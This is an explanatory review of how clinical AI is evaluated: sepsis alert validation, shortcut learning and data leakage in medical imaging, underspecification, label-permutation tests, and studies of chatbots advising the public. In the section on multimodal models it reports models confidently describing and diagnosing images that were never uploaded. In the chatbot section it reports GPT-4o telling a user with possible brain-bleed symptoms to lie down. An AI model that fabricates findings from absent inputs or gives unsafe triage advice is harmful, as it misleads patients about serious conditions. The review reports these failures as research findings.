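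The second version compared much better with clinicians than the first had. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the alert caught, it came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. So the second version seems to identify some patients before anyone has acted on a suspicion, though these lead times exclude the 40% of cases it missed.

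### Counting patients or counting alerts

The drop between the first two rows of the table comes from a change in the unit of analysis. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. The per-encounter analysis counts one high score at any time before sepsis as a success, whereas the per-prediction analysis checks whether each score was right about the patient developing sepsis in the next four hours. By the per-prediction standard, only 2% to 4% of the high scores were right, and staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one case.

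Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that evaluating a model by patient rather than by prediction overstates its performance. They ran the second version of the sepsis model, without refitting it, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This patient-level evaluation gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

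Scoring a sepsis alert by patient can hide its false alarms. Suppose a woman develops sepsis on her fifth day in hospital, and the alert goes off wrongly on each of the first three days and then correctly a few hours before onset. She counts as one success, and the three false alarms are not counted. A man without sepsis who goes home after five hours with no alert also counts as a success, but his short stay left little time for a false alarm. In the Boston data, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it.

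Tuttle and colleagues then used the same hospitalisations to evaluate each prediction separately. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

That is much lower than the per-prediction AUROCs at the other health systems, which were 0.75 to 0.86 in Wong and colleagues' study and 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues'. Refitting may explain some of the gap. The method of averaging probably matters too, because Tuttle and colleagues measured performance separately for each hour of the stay. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were also most frequent just after arrival. An AUROC that pools all hours is therefore higher partly because the model gives high scores to people who have just arrived, and staff already know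 who those people are.

Whether to count patients or alerts depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting patients is reasonable. If each high score brings a nurse to the bedside, the hospital should count alerts, because the nurse has to respond to every one.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, so an early false alarm can leave it muted when the patient becomes septic. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. This figure may be too pessimistic, because a nurse who has checked a patient once may watch her more closely afterwards, which the AUROC does not measure.

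### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. They had trained the second version of the model on their own health system's records and let it score 198,494 encounters without showing anyone the scores. They then labelled the encounters using each definition. *Sepsis-3*, which Wong and colleagues used and the model was trained on, is common in research. *SEP-1* is the basis for US hospital quality reporting and relies on signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. The *Adult Sepsis Event* (ASE) was designed for public health surveillance and requires a sustained course of antibiotics.

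| Definition | Septic encounters | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. A supplier could truthfully advertise this model with an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85, depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition with the highest AUROC also has a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet it. The AUROC of 0.63 from 2021 isn't comparable with the 0.89 here, because the Michigan team used yet another definition.

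The definition of sepsis also matters when testing whether the model flagged it before doctors suspected it. Under Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before the first culture or intravenous antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. Doctors may order lactate when they are already worried, so some of the model's apparent early detection could reflect their suspicion. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, the equivalent restriction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02. The methods were not identical, but hospitals may also differ in when they order the test.

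### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

Some models seem to work well outside the hospital they were built for. Duke University's health system developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network, for its own emergency department. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, and they concluded that the model was portable with little variation.

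This result is better than any that Epic's first version achieved outside the hospitals where it was developed, but it does not show that Sepsis Watch is the better product today. All four sites were emergency departments, where Epic's second version also does best. Valan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, of 0.18 to 0.25. Epic's second version had 0.24 at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3. We cannot rank the models by these numbers because the patients were different, but the numbers do suggest that false alarms would be a problem with either model.

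### A local check, in order

A hospital can learn most of this about its own patients before any alert reaches a nurse. It should begin with a *silent run*, in which the model scores live patients but nobody on the wards sees the results. Patel and colleagues call this the minimum. Unlike a test on old records, a silent run would show whether laboratory results and vital signs arrive in time and in the form the model requires.

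It also keeps the alert from influencing its own test. Because Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, an alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition and so be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues tested a live alert and acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their sites stayed in line with earlier years. A useful alert can also look like a false one. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, on the launch of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that the system may prompt action for patients who never develop sepsis. Early treatment may be the reason they didn't.

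The hospital should settle its *outcome definition* before anyone looks at the scores. A definition designed for national statistics may be the wrong choice if the aim is to get a nurse to the bedside early. Clinicians should then read a sample of records to see whether the computed labels agree with their judgement. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records, which is enough to expose a programming mistake. But by the rule of three, finding no errors in 35 records would rule out only error rates above about 9%.

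The hospital can next check the timing of alerts by comparing each septic patient's first alert with the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate. If most alerts come after these orders, the hospital would be paying for information its doctors already have. In Houston, half of the alerts came after sepsis itself. The same comparison gives the number of patients who become septic before the model has a usable score. Changing the alert threshold cannot help these patients.

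Choosing a *threshold* is worthwhile only after that. Epic suggested a score of 25 for the first evaluation at the Boston hospitals. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. The silent run gives the hospital its own curve, which shows how many more false alarms it would get for each additional case caught.

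The hospital should express this workload as *alert burden*, the number of alerts per nurse per shift. With a 12-hour horizon, staff at the sites Wong and colleagues studied would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. At two minutes a check, that is 42 to 70 minutes of nursing time per case. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, so the burden would fall unevenly. The hospital should also apply its muting rule to the recorded scores to see how many correct alerts it would have silenced.

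The last thing to check is how the model performs in different *subgroups* of patients. Wong and colleagues found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the underlying sepsis rates would predict. But in the Boston data, one threshold worked very differently by age. It caught 62% of septic patients overall but only 35% of those under 34, and it raised a false alarm for about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. The younger group included only 54 septic patients, so the true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Even a half is too low for a nurse to be reassured by the absence of an alert when a 25-year-old has a fever.

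Small hospitals will struggle to collect enough data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for refitting the second version. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had a combined 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, including 102 cases of sepsis. Even together, they would need about a year and a half to reach 35,000, and would still have too few septic patients to judge the model's performance in any subgroup with much confidence. Small hospitals could pool their records with similar hospitals, or use the alert only to prompt extra checks and never to rule sepsis out.

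## Finding out what the model relies on

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients shows how often it is right there, but not which features of the data produce its answers. If the model relies on the make of the X-ray machine, its accuracy may fall when the hospital buys a new one. A good score can conceal several problems, which often overlap. The model may be using a shortcut, or the answer may have leaked into its inputs. The average may hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. The training data may also fit many models equally well, including some that behave badly under new conditions.

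### Shortcuts

Training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the answer, whether the cue is a real sign of disease or medically irrelevant. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, a model can lower its loss by learning to tell the hospitals apart.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York had a pneumonia label, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana University. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from both sources combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

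The combined figure can exceed the other two because the AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

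To check that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

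When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and seemed to do worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the bottom row is too large to attribute to chance.

A review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcuts as a major reason for this.

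### Answers without an image

Newer multimodal models, LLMs that accept images as well as text, can also use shortcuts in the wording of the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six image benchmarks, with and without the images, though newer versions have since replaced those models. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks. The medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

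These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so even a model that read every image perfectly could keep 50% of its accuracy when the images are removed. A question may also mention symptoms that legitimately help with the diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues found stronger evidence of the problem by training a small text-only LLM, with 3 billion weights, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A top score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

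Multimodal models may still use an image when they have one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, and infers this by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

The more immediate danger is that an image fails to upload and the model describes it anyway. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not supplied, the models described them without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed disease in these missing images far more often than it called them normal, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and heart attack. A few lines of code would prevent this error by checking whether an image has arrived.

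Microsoft Research's *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested six models on six medical benchmarks and found that they often guessed correctly with the images removed. Trivial changes to the prompt changed some answers, and newer models with higher scores could be just as fragile as older ones.

### Leakage

Images can reveal a doctor's judgement to a model, much as antibiotic orders did with the first Epic sepsis alert. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink would be missing in real use, where the model should help the doctor make that judgement. More images of the same kind would not help, because the ink predicts cancer in those images and a model that did not use it would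 score lower.

The answer can also leak when data from one patient end up in both the training set and the test set. A retinal scan consists of many thin slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. A model that has memorised the label of one slice will get the next one right without having learned anything about the disease. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, cite a study in which splitting such scans by slice instead of by patient inflated accuracy by up to 30%, and a review that found leakage of various kinds in 294 papers. They suspect that the problem continues in newer forms of microscopy, where studies report nearly perfect accuracy on thousands of images from only a few dozen specimens.

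### Hidden subgroups

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the patient's chest, and the drain is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose that 80 of 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, and that a model detects the collapsed lung in 76 of those 80 but in only 8 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but for untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis, it is 40%.

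These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real data. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two public X-ray collections when images with drains were removed. The drain is a shortcut, and the untreated patients are a subgroup with so few people in the data that the average hides the model's worse performance on them. A model can also do worse on a subgroup for medical reasons, without any shortcut, as when a disease looks different on darker skin.

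With multimodal models, the hidden subgroup may be a type of image. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model could base its answers on the image in one field but not in another, such as chest X-rays, and that neither its accuracy nor its written reasoning would show the difference.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others per day, and *D* the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.25 when β is 0.5 and *D* is 4, but also when β is 0.35 and *D* is 10. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak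 the first has about 15% of the population infected at once and the second about 36%. The forecast therefore depends on the values from which the fitting happened to start.

In a neural network, the random starting weights can have the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, identical except for some random starting weights. The models' AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models were calibrated almost identically on four familiar cameras but clearly differently on the new one. Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more than expected for one skin type (*p* = 0.03), but the researchers had looked at several types and called the result exploratory.

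The researchers also trained 15 models to predict kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of 703,782 patients. All 15 had similar scores on the standard test. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell, by different amounts in different models. If the models had relied only on the patients' physical condition, their predictions should have stayed much the same. Two models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times.

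Readable models can have the same problem. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models, which are just weighted sums, to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, and each model used a different selection from these groups. A model's performance on British participants only weakly predicted its performance on non-British ones, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

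The choice of random seed can also make one model look better than another by chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86% of medical imaging papers on classification had a more than 5% chance of falsely claiming that a model beat its rival. That estimate left out variation between seeds, and accounting for it means such claims need more evidence.

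### Testing for suspected cues

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to remove or swap the cue and see whether the output changes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays gathered from publications and websites and on X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted the small markers that show the patient's left or right side, so the researchers swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one.

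As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, since any clumsy edit might disturb a network. None of these had as large an effect as the original swap on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

Next, testers can split the results by subgroup and scanner. In the pneumonia study, scoring each hospital separately showed that 0.931 was misleading. A model built for a single hospital needs the same check. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays every time. The two departments used machines from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). Splitting by date may also help. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUROC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another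 from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

The third method is to retrain the model with different random seeds, which usually only the developer can do. The developer trains perhaps ten copies, confirms that they do equally well on the standard test, and runs them all on the altered and divided data. If the results vary widely, the training data do not determine how the model will behave under those conditions, and the hospital needs results for the exact copy it is buying. D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing a copy that meets the requirements rather than simply averaging the outputs of all the copies, since some may be poor.

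### Shuffling the labels

The label-permutation test of Wadduwage and colleagues does not require anyone to suspect a particular cue. It is for datasets with many images from few sources, such as thousands of pictures of bacteria grown from ten patient samples, or *isolates*. Suppose five isolates are resistant to an antibiotic and five are not. The test then has these steps:

1. Train a model on the true labels and record its accuracy on the test images.
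2. Shuffle the labels between isolates, so that all the images from one isolate still share a label, but five isolates picked at random now count as resistant.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled labels and test it against those same labels.
4. Repeat for every possible shuffle, or for a large random sample of them.
5. Calculate *p*, the share of all these labellings on which accuracy was at least as high as with the true labels.

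If images of the same isolate appear in both training and test sets, a model can identify the isolate and output the label it learned for it. It will then do about as well on false labels as on true ones, and *p* will be high. There are 252 ways to choose five isolates out of ten, so the smallest possible *p* is 1/252, or 0.004.

Wadduwage and colleagues applied the test to microscope images and to Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light:

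| Task | Accuracy | *p* | Smallest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or not, microscope images | 72% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative, microscope images | 76% | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Which of two species, microscope images | 77% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Which of two antibiotics suits the bacteria, spectra | 80% | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| MRSA or ordinary *S. aureus*, spectra | 70% | 0.90 | 0.1 |

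The middle three tasks have similar accuracies but very different values of *p*, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which results to believe.

A low *p* does not show that the cue is medical. In a control experiment, the researchers planted a cue by tinting some pictures of clothes red, and *p* fell as the tint got stronger, as they intended. If a laboratory had photographed all its resistant isolates under a redder lamp, *p* would be low for the same reason. The test can expose a model that has memorised its sources, but it will miss a shortcut that tracks the true labels across sources.

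A high *p* can also mislead. Gram-positive and Gram-negative bacteria have different cell walls, so the *p* of 0.34 may only mean that ten isolates were too few to detect a difference. The test for MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists several antibiotics, had five isolates and ten possible labellings, so *p* could not have fallen below 0.1, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. The researchers took the high values to support the view that the spectra contain no sign of resistance, but five isolates are too few to establish that.

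The result also depends on the model. When the task was choosing between antibiotics, a simple network had a *p* of 0.105 and an improved one had a *p* of 0.001. In another control, which used rotated digits as the planted cue, one network's *p* rose from 0.004 at 30 degrees to 0.336 at 45 degrees, although the cue was stronger at 45. Wadduwage and colleagues attribute this to the network being too powerful for the task, and a weaker one did give more regular results. But a hospital would not know in advance which network gives the right *p*.

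### When a cue is worth using

Researchers disagree about whether relying on such cues is always a fault. DeGrave and colleagues think it is, and want evidence from explanation tools that a model uses real signs of disease before anyone uses it on patients. D'Amour and colleagues are more permissive about the kidney models. Most patients in those records had a routine blood test in the morning, while patients who worried the staff had extra tests at other hours, so the timing contained real information about risk. They say that whether relying on it causes trouble depends on how stable the pattern is where the model is used. If a hospital introduced routine evening tests, for example, an evening test would no longer indicate that the staff were worried.

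Zech and colleagues note, however, that some cues may hold at every hospital and still be of little clinical use. Staff take portable X-rays of patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and such patients may well have pneumonia more often at every hospital. But the doctor already knows that her patient cannot leave the bed, so if she adds the model's score to her own impression, she counts the same fact twice. The chest drain is even less useful as a cue, because it shows only that a colleague has already made the diagnosis.

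One way to decide whether to keep a cue is to retrain the model without it. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney data and performance on the standard test did not fall, so there was no reason to keep them. Removing the ink from the skin images would probably lower the score, but the lower score would be closer to what a doctor could expect. If removing a cue lowers real accuracy, and the cue is stable and gives the user new information, keeping it is reasonable. The hospital should then include the condition in its claim about the model, for example that the claim holds only while blood tests follow the current schedule.

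### Why a shortcut can survive every test

Testers can remove only the cues they have thought of. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed, and Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Covering a known cue may also not be enough. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so with the side marker covered, a network could still have used many other parts of the image.

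Automatic searches, too, can find only the kinds of cue they are designed to detect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in one COVID-19 collection but not in three others, which could still contain other kinds of cue.

A model can do well at a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help them wherever men and women had COVID-19 at different rates. Retraining a model with new random seeds reveals only the cues on which the copies differ. If all ten copies of a skin cancer model rely on ink, they will make similar predictions and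 the model will look stable.

Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. When D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 versions of a language model through a dozen tests, scores on one test were mostly a poor predictor of scores on another. Ratti and Zuchowski observe that people usually discover a shortcut only when the model starts to misclassify images in which the cue it relied on no longer holds.

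## Exam scores and real conversations with medical chatbots

Leading LLMs now answer about nine in ten questions from US medical licensing exams correctly. Even if no shortcut contributed to those scores, they come from questions in which a doctor has already set out the relevant findings. Someone at home with a bad headache has to decide what to type and how to interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well a model's medical knowledge reaches users in such conversations.

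### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best next step out of five: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key.

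The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses, and the researchers also gave the scenarios directly to each model, 600 times in all.

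| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than any of the three chatbot groups. It did so in a little under half of its responses, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users were significantly worse on this measure, although the paper's abstract calls them "no better than the control group".

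The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right next step. Participants chose correctly in 43% of cases overall, where guessing would give 20%, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone had scored 49% to 65%. Choosing the next step is arguably more important than naming the condition, since someone with meningitis can go to hospital without knowing what they have. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a benefit or harm of a few percentage points, but it rules out an improvement close to what the exam scores might suggest.

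The participants were also reading about symptoms rather than feeling them. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well, and we can't tell which from the study.

### Where the information got lost

The first drop in the table, from about 95% to 69%, happened largely because users gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

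*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term *preformulation gap* for the difference between what a patient first says and the worked-up case that a benchmark supplies. A doctor would ask questions to fill that gap. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letter and took a history from 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, their diagnosis at that point agreed with the one they finally accepted.

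The drop from 69% to about a third happened after the model had given a correct suggestion. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions, and 39% of those were on it, so they were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than chance. This is not very surprising, because people who can tell which of two diagnoses fits have less need for a chatbot.

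The models caused some of the errors. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another recommended both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number to one British user. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

In the most alarming example, two people describing the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a recognised warning sign of a bleed, so the example is partly another case of missing information. The advice to lie down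 was still dangerous, because those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis.

### Why other tests failed to predict this

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. For each model and scenario, they compared the exam score with how well participants had identified conditions and chosen the next step. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

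They also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, nearly twice as often as real people. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or none did. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. This is probably because an LLM given the whole scenario reports all the symptoms in much the same way every time, whereas people leave out different things.

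This makes it harder to interpret results from simulated consultations, such as those in *MentalHospital* (2026), which compared 12 LLMs with 8 clinical experts and 14 medical trainees in psychiatric interviews. On five objective measures, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. The experts also interviewed more efficiently than the best LLMs, although the LLMs expressed more empathy. If simulated patients are easier to interview than real ones, the models could be even worse at interviewing real patients.

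### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. More medical knowledge would not help much, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. A newer model would help if it asked better questions and gave clearer advice.

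A more recent experiment suggests that such changes are possible. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 American adults used a chatbot in the Google Health app before a medical appointment. Some got an agent that followed a set procedure of asking about their situation, explaining what to expect and helping them put their questions in order. Others got a plain chatbot. The agent did better in clinicians' blinded ratings and in the users' own reports. Both used the same LLM, so the improvement came from how the conversation was organised.

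The experiment does not overturn Bean and colleagues' result, because it had no group without a chatbot and its participants were preparing for a visit rather than deciding whether they needed one. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the users' ratings, so a company that measures only whether users liked a conversation will not find out whether the advice was good.

### What medical benchmarks measure

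MedQA tests whether a model can pick the right answers to exam questions, and the pass mark is about 60%. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to ordinary use. The model writes a free-text reply to a health question. Another LLM, the judge, then checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether it tells the person to call an ambulance.

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that exam-style questions often leave out context a clinician would need, and that scores on benchmarks like HealthBench can depend on which judge grades the answers. They built a benchmark called MR-Bench from real hospital data, and even advanced models did markedly worse on it than on exams.

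In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that used both benchmarks and added a third test. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, describes how the team took 100 anonymised questions that the hospital's doctors had really put to an LLM at work. Twelve doctors then rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Three of the systems were general LLMs, since updated, and two were products sold specifically to clinicians:

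| | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general LLMs outperformed the medical products on all three tests, so a hospital should not assume that a product built for medicine is better. However, the doctors' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

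A benchmark is *valid* if its scores reflect the ability that people use it to judge. Nobody relies on exams alone to judge medical students, who also spend years talking to patients under supervision. A student with a high mark can therefore usually take a patient's history, but an LLM with the same mark may not be able to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* objects that people who cite benchmark scores in favour of medical chatbots are implicitly making a claim about history-taking, which the benchmark never tested. Anyone who uses a benchmark this way should first show that models with higher scores do better in real consultations.

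By that standard, MedQA fails as a test of chatbots for the public, but it does better as a test of tools for doctors. In the NYU comparison, the five systems ranked in the same order on MedQA as on the doctors' own questions. Five systems is a small sample, and the gaps differed in size. Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by only three exam questions out of 500 but by a clear margin in the ratings. Still, the agreement makes sense, because a doctor who types a question has already examined the patient and picked out what matters, much as an exam writer does.

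### Consistency

An average score also leaves open whether a model will give the same answer again. Suppose a chatbot answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Its accuracy on that question is 5/6, or 83%. If we pick four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are right is much lower:

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 33%

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%, so the same six answers can make the chatbot look perfect or poor.

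Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this measure on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote four closely related versions of each question and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each version four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 right for only 86% of the questions on average. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large when all 16 answers had to be right. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on all 16.

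These were not medical questions. Kelly and colleagues also kept only ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. On a single try, people got 91% of the original versions right, a lower share than the best models did.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it usually got wrong, so it answered 92% of the questions correctly all 16 times. If its errors had been independent, with its accuracy of 97.8%, it would have done so for only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts where the answer varied from run to run. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can reveal varying answers but not an error it makes every time.

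Medical stress tests look for both by changing something that should not affect the answer, as with Afolabi and colleagues' false hints and the trivial prompt changes in *The Illusion of Readiness*. In a test at Mount Sinai, models tended to accept false medical claims if the wording was confident and clinical, according to HIT Consultant (2026). This is a particular risk when a model summarises records, because an error in a professionally written note looks like the rest of it.

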